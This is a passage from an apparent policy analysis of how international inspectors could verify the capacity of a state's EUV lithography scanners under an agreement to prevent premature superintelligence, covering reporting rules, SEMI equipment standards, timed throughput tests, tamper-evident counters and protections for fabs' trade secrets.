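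Analysts need only the rated throughput to calculate the fleet's capacity. The other fields help them judge whether that number is believable. The light source belongs on the list because machines of the same model can have different ones. Slides by Maas and colleagues, for example, show a plan to introduce the 3800E with a 400-watt source, although ASML had already produced more than 500 watts in tests. A state that declared the stronger source but left the declared throughput unchanged would have to explain why.

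For a machine with a new light source, a second rating at 60 mJ/cm² would show the larger gains on high-dose layers. Listing the fastest speed that the installed hardware can support would also help. Without that field, the entry for 10 May 2026 would give 220 wafers per hour but not show that a software change could raise it to 230 the next day.

The software version is probably the least useful field for estimating capacity. Suppliers update software for many reasons, including to fix faults and improve security, and most new versions may not affect speed. If every update required a report, the few that affected speed would be hard to find. States could list the current version in each regular declaration and report a change between declarations only if it raised the machine's speed.

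The paperwork for this fleet looks manageable. Two upgrades to each of 40 machines make 80 changes, and replacing 20 scanners makes another 40, since each replacement counts as one removal and one arrival. That is 120 changes in three years, less than one a week. Agreeing on what each entry means would take more effort. For example, a fab might describe a new stage as a repair while another state considered it an upgrade. Owners may also object to revealing configurations at all.

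The best argument for a machine history is that it shows when and where capacity is growing. If one fab upgraded all its scanners in a single month, a model count would not change, and an attributed count would already have included the increase. Only the dated entries in a machine history would show the sudden burst of upgrades. Monitors could then ask why the fab needed the capacity and check whether its reported chip output also rose.

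This warning would be less useful in a boom. Chipmakers in 2026 are buying upgrades because their customers want more chips than they can make, so a machine history would show bursts of upgrades even at fabs with nothing to hide. The warning would be much clearer if a state upgraded its scanners when demand was falling, or if one fab upgraded far faster than similar fabs.

### Counting passes instead of estimating speed

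A pass count avoids most of these problems. If a scanner has completed 600,000 passes in a year, analysts can establish that figure without knowing its model, dose or software. An unauthorised retrofit would not make the count wrong, since it would include every additional wafer's passes. Analysts could then use the number of passes per wafer to estimate how many wafers the fab had processed.

A drawback of counting completed passes is that the count leaves out unused capacity. At the start, the invented fleet could complete 152 million passes a year if every machine ran all the time at its rated speed. Suppose it completes 61 million, or 40 percent of the maximum. The state then upgrades and replaces its machines as before, which raises the maximum to 182 million, but orders stay the same. The pass count stays at 61 million even though capacity has risen by 19.5 percent.

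The pass count can also rise without any change to the scanners. If the original machines went from running at 40 percent of their maximum to 60 percent, the count would rise by half. Monitors who took this for new capacity would look for equipment that didn't exist.

Pass counts therefore suit a limit on how many chips a state makes each year, but not a limit on how many it could make if it broke the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets no yearly cap on chip production but would allow one as a way to prevent excess production capacity. Monitors enforcing such a cap would need some measure of capacity as well as the pass count.

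A scanner's busiest week could partly close this gap. If a machine has averaged 2,900 passes a day for a week, as one 3600D did in 2022, it can evidently run at that rate on at least some layers. Monitors could record each machine's highest weekly figure and lower it only if the machine changed. This would work a little like the test run that sets a chemical plant's declared capacity. An owner could keep the figure low by never running a machine hard, but would lose output by doing so.

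Harack and colleagues argue that all verification tools are imperfect and that states often need to combine several to offset each one's weaknesses. Pass counts and attributed counts complement each other in this way. The attributed count covers idle capacity, and the pass count can reveal machines that run faster than their attributed speed. A single high reading could come from a low-dose layer, but a scanner that stayed above its attributed speed for months would need an explanation.

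### When a state should report a change

Reporting once a year is simple and gives every state the same deadline, but an owner can finish an upgrade the day after a declaration and keep it off the record for a year. If software controls the speed, the owner could also switch its scanners back to the slower mode just before the reporting date and restore the faster one afterwards. To prevent this, each declaration should give the highest speed available on each machine at any time during the year.

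If a state had to report each change within five days, as the START treaties normally required for missiles, drift would almost disappear. The invented fleet's capacity grows by an average of about 3 wafers per hour each day over three years, so five days of unreported changes would amount to less than 0.1 percent of the total. Even if the owner upgraded all 40 of its 3800Es at once, the 8 percent error would last only until the reports arrived. However, the state would have to file 120 reports, and any of them could be late.

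A percentage threshold reduces the number of reports, but applying it to each machine separately can leave many small gains unreported. With a threshold of 5 percent per machine, an owner would not have to report an increase from 220 to 230 wafers per hour, a gain of 4.5 percent. Across 40 scanners, those unreported gains would add 400 wafers per hour, nearly the output of two original machines. The state should also measure each change from the last speed it declared. Otherwise, it could avoid reporting a large upgrade by dividing it into several small ones.

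With a threshold of 5 percent for the whole fleet, the state would have to report these steps once they added up to a gain of 870 wafers per hour over the original 17,400. It would reach that point after fully upgrading 25 of the 3800Es or replacing nine 3600Ds with 3800Fs. It would file only about three reports while its capacity rose by 19.5 percent, and the unreported increase would stay near or below 5 percent. But a fleet-wide threshold would hide a build-up at a single fab. If one fab with ten scanners doubled its speed, the fleet's total might rise by only about 10 percent, and smaller increases might never cross the threshold. Applying the threshold to each fab separately would fix this but require a few more reports.

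The timing of reports could also depend on the kind of change. Chipmakers order new scanners long in advance, so states could easily report planned replacements a year ahead. This would have given early notice of 59 percent of the invented fleet's growth. Software upgrades happen too quickly for a year's notice, but reporting them within a few days would keep the estimate almost as accurate.

A sensible combination would be a yearly declaration of every machine's model and highest speed, a report within days whenever a fab's total rises by more than 5 percent, and advance notice of new machines. Agreements that use attributed values could omit most upgrade reports, because reconfiguring a machine would not change the total.

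### When a limit leaves room for drift

Drift does no harm if a state's real capacity can't reach a dangerous level before the next correction. Negotiators would first have to decide what level is dangerous, which is a much harder question than how fast a scanner runs. Once they had a figure, the margin would be:

**margin = (dangerous capacity ÷ estimated capacity) − 1**

With steady growth, the time until drift used up the margin would be:

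**years = log(1 + margin) ÷ log(1 + g)**

At the invented fleet's 6.1 percent a year, this gives:

| Margin | Time until drift uses it up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 years |
| 25% | 3.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 years |
| 100% | 11.7 years |

Updating the speeds every two or three years would be enough with a margin of 50 percent, but with a margin of 10 percent, even a yearly update would leave little room for a sudden round of upgrades.

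Negotiators who distrust assumed growth rates can base the margin on the fastest scanner on the market instead. One hundred machines can't exceed 26,000 wafers per hour until a scanner faster than the 3800F exists. That is 49 percent above the original fleet's capacity, so a bare count would be safe for now with a margin at least that large. ASML expects a 330-wafer-per-hour scanner in about 2031. One hundred of those could process 33,000 wafers per hour, 90 percent above the original capacity, so a margin of 50 percent might not last beyond the end of the decade.

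The margin also has to cover everything else that could raise output. If negotiators based a limit on last year's pass count, a state might double or triple its production by running its machines more. A margin large enough to cover that increase would probably also cover a few years of upgrades. If negotiators based the limit on rated capacity, they would already have allowed for full use of the machines, and faster scanners would be one of the main remaining ways to exceed the estimate.

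Some drafters would accept very little risk of this kind. The commentary to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that a breakout by anyone "cannot be allowed to happen even once". Such drafters could still use a bare count, but they would have to set the number of machines by assuming that each one is the fastest available.

Suppose the parties to the agreement wanted to keep the invented state below 20,000 wafers per hour. If they counted every scanner at 260, they could allow only 76. At the original fleet's average speed of 174, those 76 would have a capacity of about 13,200, a third less than the agreement meant to permit. With an attributed count, the state would declare the model of each scanner. Its original fleet of 100 would then come to 18,800, even with every 3800E counted at 230, so the state could keep all of its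 machines.

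## Checking a machine's configuration and protecting trade secrets

An owner who wants inspectors to count 20 NXE:3800Es at 195 wafers per hour instead of 230 has to convince them that those machines lack the upgrades. Inspectors can confirm the model in a few minutes, but the speed is harder to check because some of the difference may be in software and most of the relevant records belong to the owner.

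### What an inspector can see

| Entry in a machine history | How an inspector could check it | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number and model | Read the plate and compare it with ASML's list of machines sold | High |
| Light source, stages, wafer handler | Look at the modules with the covers off | High for a whole module, low for a modified part inside one |
| Software version | Read it from the machine | Moderate, if the inspector connects to the machine directly |
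| Enabled options, source power setting | Read them from the machine | Low |
| Rated throughput | Time a run of wafers | Confirms a minimum speed only |
| Dates of past changes | Read the fab's own log | Low |

An owner could swap the plates of two scanners, but the count of each model would still be correct. Plates will become more useful if new models look like old ones, as the 3800F may look like the 3800E.

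Checking the modules takes longer because the stages of an EUV scanner move in a vacuum. Engineers would have to stop production, open the chamber and pump it down again. Inspectors would also see parts whose design ASML wants to keep secret.

A visual inspection does not reveal a machine's options or power settings. A light source that can deliver 500 watts looks the same when software limits it to 400, and a 3800E looks the same at 220 wafers per hour as at 230. Inspectors are also unlikely to be present during a software upgrade, which ASML says takes little machine time.

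### The link between a tool and the fab's computer

Fabs already collect much of the information that a machine history would contain. Their tools exchange messages with a central computer, the host, in a format set by SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's trade association. SEMI first published this message standard, E5, also called SECS-II, in 1982 and last revised it in July 2025. A companion standard, E30 or GEM, covers how a tool should behave when communicating with the host, and engineers call the combination SECS/GEM. SEMI wanted programmers to be able to write host software for many tools without knowing much about each one.

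When the host opens a connection, the tool's reply includes its model type and software revision as short pieces of text. Some fabs may already check this reply automatically. Critical Manufacturing's *Entity Types*, a manual for factory software, lists a setting that makes the software validate both items.

The reply is much less detailed than a machine history. In SEMI's sample file for an imaginary tool, the model is "Model404", the software revision is "1.0" and the field for the equipment's own identifier is blank. Two 3800Es with the same software could return identical replies even if only one had a licence to run at 230 wafers per hour.

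Another SEMI standard, E120, comes closer to what a treaty would need. It provides a common way to describe a tool's parts to the fab's data-gathering programs. According to Cimetrix's *SEMI E120*, the description gives the supplier, make, model, revision and serial number (if any) of each hardware component, and the supplier and version of each piece of software. The standard items don't include enabled options or the tool's speed, but E120 allows extensions, so a treaty body could ask suppliers to add them.

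An inspector can't trust any of these descriptions without checking them, because the fab controls the computers that display them. The free software library secsgem lets a programmer write a program that imitates the equipment and puts any text in the model and revision fields. In the library's own example, the model is "secsgem" and the revision is "0.0.6". The manual for Ignition, a commercial package, describes built-in simulators that exchange messages with the host in place of a real tool. Engineers need such programs for testing, but an inspector in the control room couldn't tell whether the reply on the screen came from a scanner or a simulator.

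Connecting the inspector's own computer directly to the scanner would rule out responses from a simulator elsewhere in the fab. ASML could go further and build a secret digital key into each machine to sign every configuration report, so that the fab could not alter a report without invalidating its signature. Harack and colleagues point out that the internet already depends on similar cryptographic checks. But other states would have to trust ASML to protect the keys, and a scanner modified without ASML's help might still report its old configuration.

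### Equipment states and productivity figures

SEMI's standard E10, first published in 1986, defines six states for a machine, which is in exactly one of them at any moment. The hours below are for a hypothetical scanner over one week.

| State | What the machine is doing | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Productive | Processing wafers for the fab | 100 |
| Standby | Ready, but waiting for wafers or an operator | 30 |
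| Engineering | Running tests and experiments | 12 |
| Scheduled downtime | Planned maintenance | 14 |
| Unscheduled downtime | Broken or under repair | 8 |
| Non-scheduled | Outside the fab's planned working time | 4 |

SEMI wrote E10 to give equipment makers and their customers a common way to measure a tool's reliability and use. According to Pomorski's *Major Revision Update for SEMI E10 Specification*, they also use it when they negotiate purchases and service contracts. An analyst could use the hours recorded under E10 to fill in two terms of the capacity formula, the hours a tool is available and the share of that time it is in use.

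However, companies classify hours differently, so the same machine can have different availability figures. INFICON's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?* describes companies that treat engineering time as unavailable if manufacturing could not have used the machine anyway. The invented scanner was available for 142 of its 164 scheduled hours, or 87 percent, if its 12 engineering hours count as available, and for 79 percent if they don't.

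An owner could also hide a machine's speed by sorting its hours dishonestly. If the scanner completed 15,000 passes that week, it averaged 150 an hour while productive. Counting the 30 standby hours as productive would lower that average to about 115.

Automatic records make it harder for a clerk to quietly relabel an hour, because the machine classifies its own time. E10 defines the states but not the events that move a machine from one to another, so SEMI wrote E58, which specifies those triggers for automated equipment. The newer E116 standard tracks whether the whole machine or a part of it, such as a robot, is idle, busy or blocked by an error, according to Kontron AIS's *SEMI E116*. The fab still stores the log, though, and could edit it later.

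E79 covers productivity, including throughput and a measure that SEMI calls overall equipment efficiency. In simplified form:

**efficiency = good wafers × shortest possible time per wafer ÷ total time**

If all 15,000 of the week's passes were good and each could have taken as little as 15.7 seconds, the efficiency was about 39 percent. An inspector who knew the number of passes and the efficiency could calculate the shortest possible time per pass, and from that the top speed the fab believes its scanner can reach. But the fab supplies that time, which depends on the dose and the pattern. If the fab entered 16.4 seconds instead, the efficiency would be 41 percent and the scanner would appear to have a top speed of 220 wafers per hour.

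A fab needs accurate figures to operate, so a dishonest owner would have to keep two sets of records. The false set would have to agree with everything else inspectors could check, such as the number of chips leaving the plant. Wasil and colleagues list "doctoring logs" as a way to defeat a data centre inspection, and it would work in a fab too if inspectors had nothing to compare the logs with. ASML's service records would be a useful cross-check, because the fab doesn't write them.

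### Timing the machine

Inspectors can measure a scanner's speed without relying on the fab's records. They first agree with the owner on a test wafer, such as one with 96 full fields exposed at a dose of 30 mJ/cm². Engineers then run these wafers through the scanner continuously while the inspectors time the interval between one wafer leaving and the next.

| | At 220 wph | At 230 wph | Difference |
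|---|---|---|---|
| One wafer | 16.4 s | 15.7 s | 0.7 s |
| 25 wafers | 6 min 49 s | 6 min 31 s | 18 s |
| 220 wafers | 60 min | 57 min 23 s | 2 min 37 s |
| Wafers in an hour | 220 | 230 | 10 |

Inspectors can measure throughput accurately enough with a stopwatch if they ignore the first few wafers and the track supplies the rest without a pause. Keeping the test conditions constant is harder. If the 3800E responds to dose as the 3600D does, an owner who secretly raised the dose from 30 to 33 mJ/cm² could make a 230-wafer-per-hour machine look like a 220-wafer-per-hour one. To detect a 1 percent change in speed, the threshold in US export law, inspectors would have to know the dose to within about 0.6 mJ/cm², or 2 percent.

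Inspectors could check the dose by bringing wafers coated with a resist of known sensitivity and having an outside laboratory measure the result. They would also need to know how clean the collector mirror was. If the mirror had lost 10 percent of its reflectivity, a 3800E that normally ran at 230 wafers per hour could slow to as little as 207.

### Why the test gives only a minimum

Even a perfectly controlled run can't establish a scanner's top speed, because engineers can slow the stages, add a short pause between wafers, switch off a faster mode or turn down the light source, and all of these are easy to reverse. If a 3800E processes 230 wafers in an hour, inspectors know it can process at least that many. If it processes 195, it may lack the upgrades, or it may have all of them and be deliberately slowed.

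Under an agreement that limits capacity, owners usually want their scanners to look slow, so the test fails in the case that matters most. The test could not support the owner's request to count 20 machines at 195. It would work better if an owner wanted to scrap an old scanner and claim an equal amount of new capacity, because the owner would then want to run the old one as fast as possible. In that case, inspectors would have to watch for a dose that was too low instead of too high.

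An upper limit on speed has to come from the machine's design. Inspectors who have identified the modules can assume the fastest speed ASML specifies for that combination, as in an attributed count.

Watching ordinary production gives a better minimum estimate of a scanner's speed than a test arranged in advance, because running slowly reduces the owner's output. Holding a 230-wafer-per-hour scanner at 195 reduces its passes by 15 percent, which the owner of a busy fab would notice. Holding it at 220 reduces them by only 4 percent, and an owner might accept that loss for years to keep some speed in reserve.

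Inspectors could install a counter where wafers leave the scanner and protect it with a tamper-evident seal. Wasil and colleagues describe the seals that the IAEA uses on nuclear material. Each has its own identifier, and inspectors check it for damage when they visit. The counter could record the shortest average interval between wafers over any 25 consecutive wafers, so a single fast hour would show up even if the scanner ran slowly for the rest of the year.

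Fab engineers would probably know if their managers were running a scanner below its full speed. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers. They also suggest regular in-person interviews with employees, in case a government tries to stop them from contacting inspectors.

### What fabs would fear to reveal

A counter that recorded every interval between wafers would reveal a lot about how a fab makes its chips. An NXE:3600D takes 22.5 seconds per wafer at 30 mJ/cm². If one regularly took 25 seconds on standard fields, a competitor could infer a dose of roughly 33 to 40 mJ/cm² and use that to guess the resist. Most fabs would regard both the dose and the resist as trade secrets.

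Layer counts are also easy to infer. If a plant reported 2 million EUV passes and 100,000 finished wafers, its process would need an average of 20 passes per wafer. Chips of different sizes often need different numbers of fields, so a log with two typical intervals between wafers might show that the fab makes two main products and how much of each. Long gaps would show how busy the scanners are, and a customer who knew they were often idle could bargain for a lower price.

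Governments also have reasons for secrecy, for example if a plant makes chips for the military. Harack and colleagues use the term "transparency-security tradeoff" for cases where a state may believe that the openness needed to prove its compliance would make it less secure. Koopmanschap and Barten's survey covers only technical feasibility and leaves out commercial and sovereignty concerns, so its count of three proposals with fab inspections doesn't show whether fabs would accept them.

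A timed run reveals little about trade secrets, because the test wafers don't carry a real product and the agreed dose needn't be one the fab uses. The scanner's model and rated speed are not very sensitive either, since ASML publishes specifications for its scanners. The most valuable secrets are in the records of normal production.

### Protections and what they cost

The simplest protection is to report figures in bands. After its upgrades and replacements, the invented fleet of 100 scanners has a true capacity of 20,800 wafers per hour. The table shows what analysts could work out from different declarations if 3600Ds run only at 160 wafers per hour, 3800Es at 195, 220 or 230, and 3800Fs at 260.

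| What the state declares for each machine | Possible capacity of the fleet | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in bands of 50 wph, no model | 19,000–24,000 wph | 5,000 |
| Speed in bands of 25 wph, no model | 20,000–22,500 wph | 2,500 |
| Model only | 19,400–20,800 wph | 1,400 |
| Model, and speed in bands of 50 wph | 20,400–20,800 wph | 400 |
| Model, and speed in bands of 25 wph | 20,800 wph | 0 |

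A model name is more informative than a throughput band, even a fairly narrow one. Once analysts know the model, they can work out a machine's speed from a band 25 wafers per hour wide, because only one known speed for each model fits inside it. If the band is 50 wide, the only thing they can't determine is whether the 3800Es have received the last upgrade.

Bands are more useful for figures that fabs really want to hide. Suppose the state reported only that its scanners had run at 50 to 75 percent of their maximum output. The fleet could complete 182 million passes running at full speed all year, so the actual number could be from 91 million to 137 million. An analyst who assumed the midpoint could be off by up to 20 percent of the midpoint in either direction.

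A fab could instead keep its full records on site under seal and open them only if another state challenged its declaration. So that inspectors could detect later changes, the fab would give them a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. A hash does not show that the record was true when the fab wrote it.

Until someone opens the records, analysts have only the list of models, so up to 6.7 percent of this fleet's capacity is uncertain. States may also be reluctant to issue a challenge because it amounts to an accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections at short notice, but no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

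Inspectors could open a few records at random each year without accusing anyone. If 20 of the fleet's 100 records were false and inspectors opened ten, they would have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one false record. If only five were false, the chance would be 42 percent. Inspectors would still need a way to recognise a false record, such as a counter showing a higher speed than the record lists.

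Inspectors could also stay outside the building. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, monitors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving a missile plant but could not enter the plant itself. At a fab, monitors at the gate could count finished wafers without learning the dose or the number of layers. They would not know about idle scanners or recent upgrades, so they could check a limit on production but not a limit on capacity.

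The last option is to report totals for each site instead of figures for each machine. A site with ten 3800Es might declare 2,250 wafers per hour, which would be correct if five of them ran at 220 and five at 230. The total is as accurate as a full list, but harder to check. If inspectors timed one scanner at 230, they couldn't tell whether the declaration was correct or all ten ran at 230, for a true total of 2,300. They would have to time at least six to expose the understatement, because a total of 2,250 leaves room for only five machines at 230. At a site with a single scanner, the total would reveal that machine's rate.

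Site totals also reveal how busy the scanners are if the state reports both passes and capacity, because anyone can divide one by the other. The inspection agency could keep the two figures confidential and announce only whether each site stayed within its limits. Other states would then have to trust the agency's arithmetic without being able to check it.
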